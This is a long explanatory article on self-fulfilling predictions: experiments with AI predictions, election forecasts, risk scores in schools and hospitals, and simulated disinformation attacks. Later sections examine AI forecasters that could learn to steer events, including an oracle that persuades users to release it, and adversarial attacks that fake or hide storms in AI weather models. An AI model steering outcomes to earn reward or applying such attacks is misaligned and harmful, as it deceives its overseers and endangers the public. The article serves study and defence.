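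Participants knew nothing about the AI's record, but on average they guessed that it was right about 62% of the time. At that accuracy, taking only Box B would pay an average of $1.86 (0.62 × $3), while taking both boxes would pay $2.14 ($1 + 0.38 × $3). The AI would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time for Box B alone to pay more. Participants who took only Box B did not rate the AI as clearly more accurate than those who took both boxes did.

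Predictions by human experts also change people's choices. In a third experiment, participants read short stories about a job interview, a mobile data coupon and a freelance task, each with the same structure as the box game. They chose the equivalent of Box B alone in 11% of cases when nobody had made a prediction, in 27% when an AI had made one, and in 37% when a human expert had.

A fourth experiment ran for five rounds, with the supposed AI making the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 59%, which Naito and Shirado call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning explains much of the rise. When the AI always predicted "both boxes", Box B was empty in every round, so people who took only that box earned nothing until they switched. More strikingly, 31% of that group still took only Box B in the last round, after seeing it empty four times.

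These experiments involved strangers online and stakes of a few dollars. Participants learned what the AI had predicted only from feedback after each round. The results therefore show that people reason differently when told that an AI can predict their choices, but not that an AI could push them towards a particular choice by announcing it as its prediction.

### Do election forecasts keep voters at home?

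A published election forecast can give people less reason to vote if it makes the result seem settled. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's chance of winning instead of an expected vote share, though the same polls can support either figure. In a survey of 4,151 Americans about an imaginary Senate race, people who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected, on average, a share of 56.5%. People who read the equivalent chance of winning, 87%, expected a share of 64.6%. Nearly 9% of those who saw only a chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for the vote share.

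The researchers had 1,171 people play a voting game for money to test whether such impressions change behaviour. Each player started with $15, joined a team and saw a forecast with randomly assigned figures. Voting for the team cost $1. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When the forecast moved 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) of 1.8 to 5.1. A move of 40 points, to odds of 90%, cut voting by 6.9 points. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

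The drop in voting was about the same whether a player's team was ahead or behind. If real forecasts work like this, they lower turnout on both sides and might not change who wins. Westwood and colleagues suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because the sites that published them had left-leaning audiences. A forecast can tilt an election in this way only if one side's supporters see it, or believe it, more than the other's.

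The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the turnout claim in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, had objected that the people in the survey were underconfident. He had an interest in the answer, but the survey results support his objection. People who read that a candidate had an 87% chance of winning estimated it at 70% on average. They were more confident about who would win when the forecast gave a chance of winning than when it gave a vote share, but still less confident than the forecast warranted.

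Evidence from real elections conflicts. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports field experiments in US elections for governor, in which telling people how close the race was did not change whether they voted. Westwood and colleagues reply that such experiments sent the information on postcards, which people may not have read, and they cite another in which a telephone call about a close race raised turnout among those who answered. Their reply has little force against the Gerber team's 2010 experiment, which asked voters about the race before and after showing them a poll. Westwood and colleagues also report a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls, however, show the result with near certainty, which a forecast made weeks ahead cannot do.

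Markets have reacted to a false forecast within minutes. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly and wrongly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, based on partial counts. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt went above 50%, and the yield on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one evening with no comparison group, but there was little other American news at the time, and financial experts thought traders were preparing for higher inflation under a Republican House. FiveThirtyEight changed its method shortly afterwards. Anyone who had known in advance that the forecast would be wrong could have traded on it.

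### A dropout score in Wisconsin

Many risk scores go to institutions that make decisions on other people's behalf. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023. Each year it estimated every middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, using more than 40 facts such as test scores and family income. It labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk and advised schools to help the high-risk group first. A high-risk label should therefore be self-negating, because the help it brings should make the pupil more likely to graduate.

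Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked this with records of about 215,000 pupils. The system sorted pupils well by risk. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate group and under 70% of the high-risk group. To find out whether the labels themselves affected graduation, the researchers compared pupils just above and just below the cutoff between moderate and high risk. A pupil whose estimated chance of graduating was a little over 75% got a moderate label, and one a fraction of a point lower got a high-risk label. These pupils are practically alike in everything except the label, so any sudden difference in graduation at the cutoff is probably caused by the label.

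Among the 1,888 pupils within one point of that cutoff, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A moderate label instead of a low one raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero. If the 4.8-point gain is real, it is substantial. Perdomo and colleagues compare it to moving a pupil from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one at the 85th.

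The cutoff method also gives the best available estimate of what a small falsification would do, because moving a score across the cutoff changes only the pupil's label. On this evidence, the average effect of one altered label on graduation is between slightly harmful and quite helpful. The estimate covers only pupils near the cutoff, so the effect could be different if someone raised a pupil's score from very low to very high.

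Earlier trials also found little effect. The US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others but did no better on suspensions or poor grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Nobody knows at which step the effect was lost. Wisconsin gave schools no firm instructions on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what help pupils received. Counsellors may have ignored the labels, or responded with help that did not work. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson (2020) that officials may disregard predictions that conflict with their own preferences. Such officials would also weaken the effect of a manipulated score.

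The scores consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, and the gap is much too large to be explained by warnings that kept would-be dropouts in school. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated roughly 80% of the time, a difference of 45 points, whereas the label's effect at the cutoff is unlikely to exceed 12 points. Most of the gap must therefore be error in the model. The error also differed by race, since non-white pupils with the same 80% graduation rate had scores of about 60%. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached these white pupils before non-white pupils who were just as likely to graduate.

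Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual scores. School and district characteristics, such as size and budget, were enough to identify pupils just as suitable for help, and five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings based on whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and easier to act on.

### When a hospital follows the score

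A Wisconsin counsellor could ignore the label, but hospitals often write a cutoff into their treatment protocol, so that the prediction determines who gets treated. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can harm patients while the model appears to improve.

In one example, a hospital decides to reserve radiotherapy near the end of life for the patients likely to live longest, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a poor prognosis and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital is now treating patients who would not benefit instead of those who would.

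To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60 of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Another 100 have fast-growing tumours, and 40 of them survive six months with radiotherapy but 20 without it. Medical researchers often judge a model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

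| Policy | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

When the hospital acts on the prediction that these patients will do badly, twenty more people die within six months. The AUC goes up because the prediction comes true more often.

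A calibration check would catch this at first, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients now survive. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model on its new patients, the updated model will predict 20% and be exactly right, and nothing in the hospital's current data will show that anything is wrong. van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay calibrated before and after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment made no difference, so staying calibrated throughout is a sign that the model was useless.

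A hospital that withdraws models whenever their accuracy drops may also withdraw ones that help patients. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk of a heart attack and 100 others a 10% risk, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. The drug prevents 15 heart attacks, but it also brings the two groups' risks closer together, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

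van Amsterdam and colleagues ran simulations over what they considered reasonable ranges of treatment effects. Harmful models that kept or improved their AUC turned up even when the treatment helped patients on average, and in some runs the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They used no patient data, and their proofs assume that before the model arrived doctors treated either everyone or no one. Real doctors do sometimes hold back treatment on the strength of a prognosis. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. How many patients have lost a useful treatment this way is unknown. To measure it, the researchers recommend giving a model to some randomly chosen care-givers and withholding it from others, then comparing how their patients fare.

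### False messages in simulated cities

Because researchers can't send a false alert to a whole city, they have asked people what they would do and fed the answers into simulations. *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (Raman, AlShebli and colleagues, 2019) studied a fake offer of half-price electricity from 8 to 10 in the evening. If enough households moved their consumption into those hours, when demand was already at its peak, power lines would overload and shut down.

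Researchers showed the offer to 5,124 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their electricity use and to pass the message on, and the researchers treated a rating of 7 as a 70% probability. They then simulated the message spreading among a million people, 200,000 of whom received it directly. In the simulation, 11% to 30% of the million had acted on it by the evening peak, depending on how friends influenced one another.

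In a model of Greater London with electric cars at 20% adoption, 11% compliance cut power to 7.3% of residents, and 30% compliance cut power to everyone. The outcome depended just as heavily on the grid's spare capacity. If the operator made no upgrades between 2020 and 2025, 5% compliance would black out the whole city. If it had built enough capacity by 2025 for the electric cars expected in 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everybody complied. The real network's layout is secret, so the researchers assumed that power lines follow the roads, and the percentages depend on that assumption.

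In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020) surveyed 3,301 people about a false text message reporting a road accident, and 89% rated their likelihood of avoiding the road at 6 or more out of 10. The researchers then simulated a day's traffic in Chicago with false reports about ten places. About 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer when a quarter of drivers believed the reports, compared with about 29,300, or about 27 times as many, when three quarters did.

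Most drivers' journey times barely changed, however. When half of the drivers complied, 9.3% had slower journeys and 7.3% had faster ones, because keeping cars off certain streets can speed up traffic elsewhere, an effect called Braess's paradox. When the false reports concerned randomly chosen places, about as many drivers gained time as lost it.

These simulations rest on what people say they would do, which is a weak guide to what they actually do. In the survey by Westwood and colleagues, about 93% of respondents said they would vote in the imaginary election whatever forecast they saw, and American turnout is never that high. If people followed a fake electricity offer a third as often as they say they would, the London model would produce a local fault instead of a citywide blackout. But the messages came from an unfamiliar sender called "SMSAlert" or, in some versions of the electricity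 survey, from a friend. A message that appeared to come from the power company or the police might get more compliance. False emergency alerts offer a better test because recipients did not know that anything was being tested.

Later work has improved the models more than the evidence on compliance. *Day-to-Day Traffic Network Modeling under Route-Guidance Misinformation* (2026) simulates a navigation service that gives false travel times over many days, while drivers' trust in it changes. The simulated attack is deliberately extreme, and the model omits any defences the service would have. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* models how defenders of a power network could keep supplying electricity when consumers act on false information.

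### Large, small and unmeasured effects

Putting the effects in the same unit, people or cases per hundred, makes them easier to compare, although they measure different things.

| Change in the prediction | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google's top result moves to second place | 19 fewer clicks on it | Randomised, real searches |
| An "AI system" replaces a random device | 15 to 30 more people give up a sure dollar | Randomised, small stakes |
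| Forecast moves from even odds to 90% | 7 fewer votes | Randomised game |
| Moderate-risk label becomes high-risk | 5 more graduates, plausibly from 2 fewer to 12 more | Pupils near a cutoff |
| Search advertisement moves up to the first slot | 0.5 more clicks | Observational |
| Hospital treats by predicted survival | Unknown | Proofs and simulations |
| False discount or accident report | Unknown | Surveys and simulations |

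People seem to respond most to predictions when they have little other information. A Google user can't judge a page before opening it, and players of the box game knew nothing about the AI or what was in Box B. In the voting game, players knew what a vote cost and what a win was worth, and most did the same thing whatever the forecast was. This is a guess from a few studies that differ in many other ways, but it would explain why weather warnings, which few households can check, are so persuasive.

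Effects also shrink when several steps separate a prediction from the outcome. A dropout label raises graduation only if a counsellor reads it, the school has help to offer, and the help works. If counsellors acted on half the labels and their help kept one in ten of those pupils from dropping out, a hundred labels would produce five extra graduates, which is about what Perdomo and colleagues estimate. A hospital protocol skips most of those steps because a changed score changes the treatment directly. The effect on patients could therefore be much larger than anything in the Wisconsin data, but nobody has measured it.

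A small response can still do great harm when the outcome depends on a narrow margin. The 5% compliance that brings down the unimproved London grid is no larger than the effects in the voting game. A three-point fall in turnout on one side only would have mattered in Michigan in 2016, which Clinton lost by 0.2%, but not in a state that one party wins by twenty points.

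## Could an AI forecaster learn to steer people by itself?

In the cases so far, a person or an institution chose the forecast or the rule for acting on it. But when developers reward an AI system for accuracy, and its forecasts affect the events they describe, training may favour forecasts that come true because they were made, even if nobody intends it.

The concern comes partly from research on how to use a very capable AI safely. One proposal is to build an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pointed out that an oracle sealed off in every other way still affects the world through its answers. They deliberately assumed the worst, that the oracle gives whichever answer earns the most reward and that some answer would persuade its users to release it. Their argument also covers milder cases, such as when an oracle predicts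 that a share will rise and investors buy it, pushing the price up.

Developers score a forecaster by comparing its forecasts with later events. A forecaster can score well by learning to predict those events or by steering people so that events match its forecasts, as in the bank example. Training that keeps whatever scores well may therefore keep both behaviors.

Abram Demski turned the problem into a short story on the forum LessWrong, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), in which people argue about what a general-purpose prediction machine will do. An intern observes that several forecasts might each come true if published, so the machine must somehow end up with one of them. A mathematician replies that ordinary training only moves the machine's output towards what happened, so the output might settle on a self-fulfilling forecast or might cycle without settling. An economist compares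 the machine to a prediction market, where traders bet on future events. They profit most from outcomes that nobody else expected, which gives them a reason to cause them. Demski does not fully endorse any of these views.

The mathematician's objection is serious. *Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, argued that a powerful predictor would publish whichever self-fulfilling forecast gave it the best score, but its author later retracted the argument. Suppose forecasts A and B would each come true if issued, and the model issues A 70% of the time and B 30%. A then happens in 70% of cases, and training on those cases teaches the model to keep the same proportions. If B is easier to predict, the model gets better at describing B, but it does not issue B more often. In the bank example, too, retraining did not reliably lead to the best-scoring forecast, because the result depended on the starting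 point. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets of small traders also settle near a forecast that comes true, without favouring the one with the best score.

Ordinary retraining can still do damage, even when no step in it rewards the system for influencing what it predicts. Suppose a shop orders as many loaves as its system forecasts, and demand is 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the rest. A forecast of 100 leads to sales of 80 or 100, which average 90. The system retrains on those sales and forecasts 90, then 85, and eventually 80. The shop then sells 80 loaves every day, so the forecast is always correct, but a third of the demand on busy days goes unmet.

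### Experiments that brought the incentive out

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike looked for the kinds of training that do reward influence. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes, as when a news recommender drives some of its readers away. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system would gain from the shift but training does not lead it to pursue that gain.

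In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and is penalized by the squared error. The best honest prediction is zero for both. The researchers added a loophole that makes the first number exactly zero in the next round if the second prediction is above 0.5. Using the loophole adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number but removes all the error on the first, so it lowers the total error whenever the first number's variance exceeds 0.25.

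With plain training, which adjusts the program after each error, the program did not exploit the loophole. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of the program, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies how fast each one learns. Copies that happened to predict above 0.5 made smaller errors afterwards, so they were copied more often. Large populations of copies often ended up exploiting the loophole, although the penalty had not changed.

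Another test was a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more now but costs a full point in the next round. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so it should always defect. With an outer loop, it often cooperated instead. Even without one, programs trained with a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. A program that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the last round too, so Q-learning credited the current move with points that the earlier one had earned.

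The experiment closest to real forecasting used a simulated news recommender, which predicted what each reader would click and put that kind of article on top. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. The outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The outer loop increased these shifts only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a system must predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the results are evidence about training methods, not real readers.

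### How developers train forecasters now

In practice, an AI forecaster can learn to steer people only if its readers can affect the outcome, training rewards the results of that influence, and training can detect which forecasts move people.

Developers of language models that forecast events mostly avoid rewarding influence, because they train on questions whose answers are already known. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket, rewarded it by its Brier score, and limited its web searches to material published before each question's cutoff date. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) creates training questions from daily news. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a comparison model in a similar way on 52,183 questions that resolved between August 2025 and February 2026,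 using evidence from more than 30 days before each answer. In these cases the event was over before the model forecast it, so the model could not improve its score by changing the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (2026) rewards a model for four separate forecasts of each event once the outcome is known, which is equally harmless as long as nobody acts on the forecasts.

The safeguard weakens once the public starts using a model. If its developers retrain it on questions that resolved after its release, its own forecasts will have helped bring about some of the answers. Choosing between versions by their live accuracy is riskier still, because a company that ran ten versions for a month and kept the best would be repeating Krueger's outer loop on its own users. *AlphaBet* avoids this by choosing among saved versions of its comparison model using 1,000 questions from March 2026, which were also already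 settled.

Readers' reactions to a forecast can affect some outcomes, such as a share price, but not others, such as a hurricane. These reactions can also make a forecaster look skilled when it has learned nothing. Naito and Shirado warn that observers may mistake a rise in accuracy like the one in their box game for real predictive ability.

A program can learn which forecasts move people without understanding people. The program that exploited the loophole consisted of two adjustable numbers. A language model can draw on far more information, since its training text includes accounts of panics and market bubbles. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* adds that a predictor doesn't need a detailed model of itself to make self-fulfilling prophecies. If it treats itself as a forecaster whose predictions always come true, almost any forecast will look likely once it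 assumes that it will publish that forecast.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody saw

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

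*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the answer, *S* is a proper score, and *I* is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 if it did not. A published answer earns nothing whatever it leads to. The best strategy is therefore to report the value of *F* to expect if nobody reads the answer.

One experiment tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. A published forecast partly fulfilled itself, making the profit 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network received feedback only on hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. But when a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, the network published 6 and the company earned 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, which the network could not learn without feedback on published forecasts.

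Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, mainly objects that a forecast for a world in which nobody read it describes the wrong world once people have read it. But such a forecast may be what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of future risks should keep themselves from coming true. If silence has the same effect as a forecast of zero, a counterfactual forecaster in the earlier outbreak example would publish about 80%, and the risk would then fall to 24%.

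Hiding answers also has practical drawbacks. A system that hides one answer in a hundred gets only one training example per hundred questions, and people go without the hidden forecasts. No health agency could withhold outbreak warnings at random to train a model. Users also can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes hiding answers only inside the system's own model of the world. No real user would miss an answer, but the forecasts would depend on how accurate that model is. Training on questions that are already settled has much the same benefit with few drawbacks, because nobody had seen the new model's forecasts when the events took place.

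Heitzig would let the forecast influence people but remove the oracle's choice among forecasts that would come true. In his example, a start-up's chance of success becomes 10%, 80% or 90% if an oracle announces that figure, though the 80% is an unstable point between the other two. Suppose the chance is 40% when the oracle gives no answer. Under fairly mild conditions, his rule then gives a range from 10%, the forecast that repeated questioning would eventually reach, to 40%, the no-answer figure. This leaves the oracle no choice of forecast, but the range is so wide that an investor who would act at 25% learns little from it.

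### Limiting the reward to the next step

Another remedy is to reward a system only for its current answer, so that it gains nothing by setting up later ones. This guards against a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke combine the rule with a short list of permitted answers and call the result a low-bandwidth oracle. The design does not stop a single forecast from causing its own outcome, because that outcome still decides the forecast's score. They therefore recommend it for questions where publishing the answer would not change which answer is best. The short list also limits how much information an answer can carry.

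Krueger and colleagues showed that such a limit is hard to enforce, because their outer loop rewarded long-term effects in programs trained only on immediate results. Their fix, context swapping, moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that a different program inherits the effects of its actions. This reduced undesirable behaviour to near the ordinary level in the two simple tests, though it sometimes still reached 20% with small populations. Context swapping did not work well in the news recommender.

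Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose the stricter rule that the results of publishing a forecast must never affect training or the choice between versions. They prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because causing serious harm would take coordinated errors across many answers and nothing in the training would push towards that rare combination. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or people who misuse an honest predictor. Taken strictly, the rule would stop a lender from correcting its model with the repayment records of the borrowers the model had scored.

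Changing the scoring rule helps less. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules under which the best-scoring forecast is as close as desired to one that comes true, but these rules penalise errors enormously more at some probabilities than at others. If several forecasts would come true, the highest or the lowest still scores best. For questions with three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan found simple rules that remove the incentive to steer people in a model where users can also audit the forecaster.

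### Is one forecast influential enough?

Most forecasts probably have too little influence on events to have a detectable effect in training. Suppose an event has a 20% chance when the forecaster publishes 20%, and raising or lowering the published figure by one percentage point raises or lowers the chance by 0.01 points. The best-scoring forecast is then 19.7%, which improves the average Brier score by about 0.000009 compared with publishing 20%. Luck typically moves the score of a single forecast by about 0.24. If developers tested a version that publishes 20% and one that publishes 19.7% on separate events, each would need about 1.4 billion forecasts before the improvement was as large as the random error in the comparison.

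Recommenders and search rankings are more likely to learn steering than today's language-model forecasters. With ten times as much influence, so that each point in the published forecast shifts the event's probability by a tenth of a point, the best-scoring forecast is about 16%, and about 100,000 forecasts from each version are enough. A large search engine or video platform makes that many predictions very quickly, and the experiment with Google's search results showed that its influence can be even greater. Companies also commonly test new versions on separate groups of users and keep the one that gets the most clicks, which rewards making users' habits more predictable.

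Nobody appears to have documented an AI forecaster learning to steer people outside a toy setting. This is only weak reassurance, because a forecaster that steered successfully would look accurate. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists self-fulfilling forecasts among the risks that still need research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a direct test for language models. Researchers would tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They would then tell the model that they will ignore its answer and ask again. If it favoured simpler experiments only when it expected people to act on its answer, that would be evidence of steering.

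## Can an AI forecast be falsified through its data?

Developers of AI forecasters rarely control the measurements behind each new forecast, so someone could falsify a forecast by altering its measurements, without changing the model. Researchers have studied this mostly in weather forecasting, where many leading models are public and many countries run the instruments.

### From instruments to a starting map

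A global weather model starts from an estimate, called the analysis, of temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at points on a grid around the world. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and passes about 60 million to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from some 90 satellite instruments. Satellites detect radiation, and software has to infer temperature and humidity from it, so weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys are still needed to check the satellite data.

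Data assimilation turns these readings into a starting map. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the centre combines new observations with a short-range forecast. That forecast started from the previous map, so it carries forward what earlier readings showed and fills gaps where there are no instruments. Both sources contain errors, and the method gives less weight to whichever is usually less accurate.

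Suppose the short-range forecast for one point is 18 °C and is typically off by 1 °C, while a satellite reading there is 20 °C and is typically off by 2 °C. In the simplest version of the method, the weight of each figure is one divided by the square of its typical error. The forecast gets a weight of 1 and the reading a weight of 0.25, so the estimate is

(1 × 18 + 0.25 × 20) / (1 + 0.25) = 18.4 °C.

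If someone changes the reading to 25 °C, the estimate rises to 19.4 °C, so falsifying the reading by five degrees moves the estimate by one. With nine other unaltered readings of the same quality nearby, the estimate moves by less than 0.4 °C. A reading of 25 °C is also seven degrees from the forecast, about three times the usual gap, so a quality check might well reject it. Forecast centres run such checks routinely. ECMWF's *Behind every forecast* (2026) describes how the centre monitors incoming data for anomalies.

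Assimilation and quality control therefore protect well against crude falsification, but much less against changes smaller than an instrument's ordinary errors, because nobody can tell such changes from noise.

### False extremes in GenCast

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, tested whether changes that small could still produce a false forecast. They targeted GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that uses two successive weather maps to predict the next one, 12 hours ahead, then feeds its output back in to predict further ahead. It is a diffusion model, so it starts each new map as random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the two earlier maps. Different random starts give different forecasts, and a set of these, called an ensemble, shows how uncertain the outlook is.

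Adversarial observations are small, deliberate changes to input measurements, computed to make a forecasting model give a chosen wrong forecast. AI models are vulnerable to them because of how they learn. Training repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the model's error, and the same mathematics can show how a slight change in each input would change the forecast. Suppose that each of a million input values can shift a forecast by one unit up or down. Random errors would mostly cancel out and typically shift the forecast by about 1,000 units, but errors that all push the same way would shift it by a million. Real models do more than add up their inputs, but this is why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail when the errors are chosen deliberately.

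The researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date in 2022. For each place, they tried to make the forecast show a false extreme of wind, temperature or rain by changing the starting maps two days earlier. A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from the seasonal norm by more than a threshold based on the largest departures in the historical record.

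The researchers limited the changes to what they estimated one satellite could introduce. About 100 weather satellites feed ECMWF's system, so an average one accounts for roughly 1% of the total observation error. They capped the added noise at 0.25% of the typical error of a short-range forecast, which they consider less than one satellite's share. Their abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the experiment limited the amount of noise, not the share of measurements changed, and the changes could fall anywhere on the globe.

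| Variable | Added noise needed for a false extreme, on average | Average change in the forecast at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain over 12 hours | under 0.05% | +221 mm |

The wind figure is 111 km/h averaged over 12 hours, about as strong as the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane. To produce a false extreme, the attack needed at most a third of the noise the researchers allowed. It needed somewhat more for places far from the equator, but still stayed within the limit. Two existing methods for attacking diffusion models could not produce extreme wind or rain within that limit, and only one could produce extreme heat.

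Imgrund and colleagues write that such forecasts would trigger early warning systems in practice. They did not test a warning system, and in most services a forecaster decides whether to warn. A forecaster would find it hard to believe in hurricane-strength winds in an inland city such as Leipzig with no storm on any other map. False forecasts just past the warning threshold are more worrying, because they are more plausible and need less tampering.

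### Hiding a real storm

A missed disaster can do more harm than a false alarm, so the researchers also tried to hide three real events. They kept the same 0.25% limit and changed the starting maps two and a half days before each event's peak, when GenCast's unaltered forecast was correct.

Cyclone Amphan brought heavy rain and floods to South Asia in May 2020. The altered forecast showed no rain in the target region. Its intermediate maps showed the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land, which a forecaster might find believable.

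The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. The researchers targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the predicted heat also disappeared from neighbouring areas, and predicted temperatures on the North Sea coasts fell to between 5 and 10 °C. Any European forecaster would investigate such low temperatures at the peak of summer, although the researchers think a more careful attack could avoid the overshoot.

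For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers shifted the forecast track away from New Orleans to a landfall they had chosen, instead of removing the storm. Under the response thresholds described earlier, residents who would evacuate at a 10% chance of a direct hit would have stayed at home.

The researchers chose these three famous events themselves, so the results show that hiding an event is possible, but not how often an attempt would work.

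### Attacks on other models

Soon after the GenCast study, *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) steered AI forecasts for chosen places towards chosen values, using inputs that stayed close to the originals. Later studies attacked different models and allowed much larger changes to the inputs, so their success rates are not comparable with those in the GenCast study.

In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method they call WAAPO to alter the input data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model released in 2022. They tried to make its 24-hour temperature forecast look like the weather expected five days ahead. With no limit on the changes, the forecast came out closer to the false target than to the true weather, but they admit that a meteorologist would readily notice such inputs. Changing only the temperature near the ground worked about as well. When they confined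 the changes to South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target. They suspect that the model mixes neighbouring regions as it steps forward in time, which dilutes a local change.

In the WAAPO attack on FourCastNet, the typical change to an altered value was larger than the random noise the model is known to tolerate. It was about 2.5 times as large when the attack altered temperature worldwide and about twice as large when it altered temperature only over South America. The WAAPO paper describes the changes as smaller than the noise, with total sizes of 57% and 11% of the noise respectively. That comparison is misleading because the noise total covers 20 variables across the whole globe, while the attack altered only one. So WAAPO shows that FourCastNet follows a large, well-aimed change, which is much less surprising than the GenCast result.

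Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, used a method called Cyc-Attack to attack forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks. They used GraphCast, an earlier Google DeepMind model, and a program that finds cyclones on the forecast maps and joins their positions into a track. They tried tampering with the maps that go into GraphCast and with the forecast that comes out.

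Tampering with the finished forecast worked best. In forecasts of ten major cyclones running nine and a half days ahead, it produced 75% of the target tracks, compared with 22% for the best existing method and 10% for an adaptation of the GenCast method. A track counted as a success if at least half of its positions lay close to the target. But someone who can rewrite a finished forecast has already broken into the forecasting system, and could rewrite a physics-based forecast in the same way.

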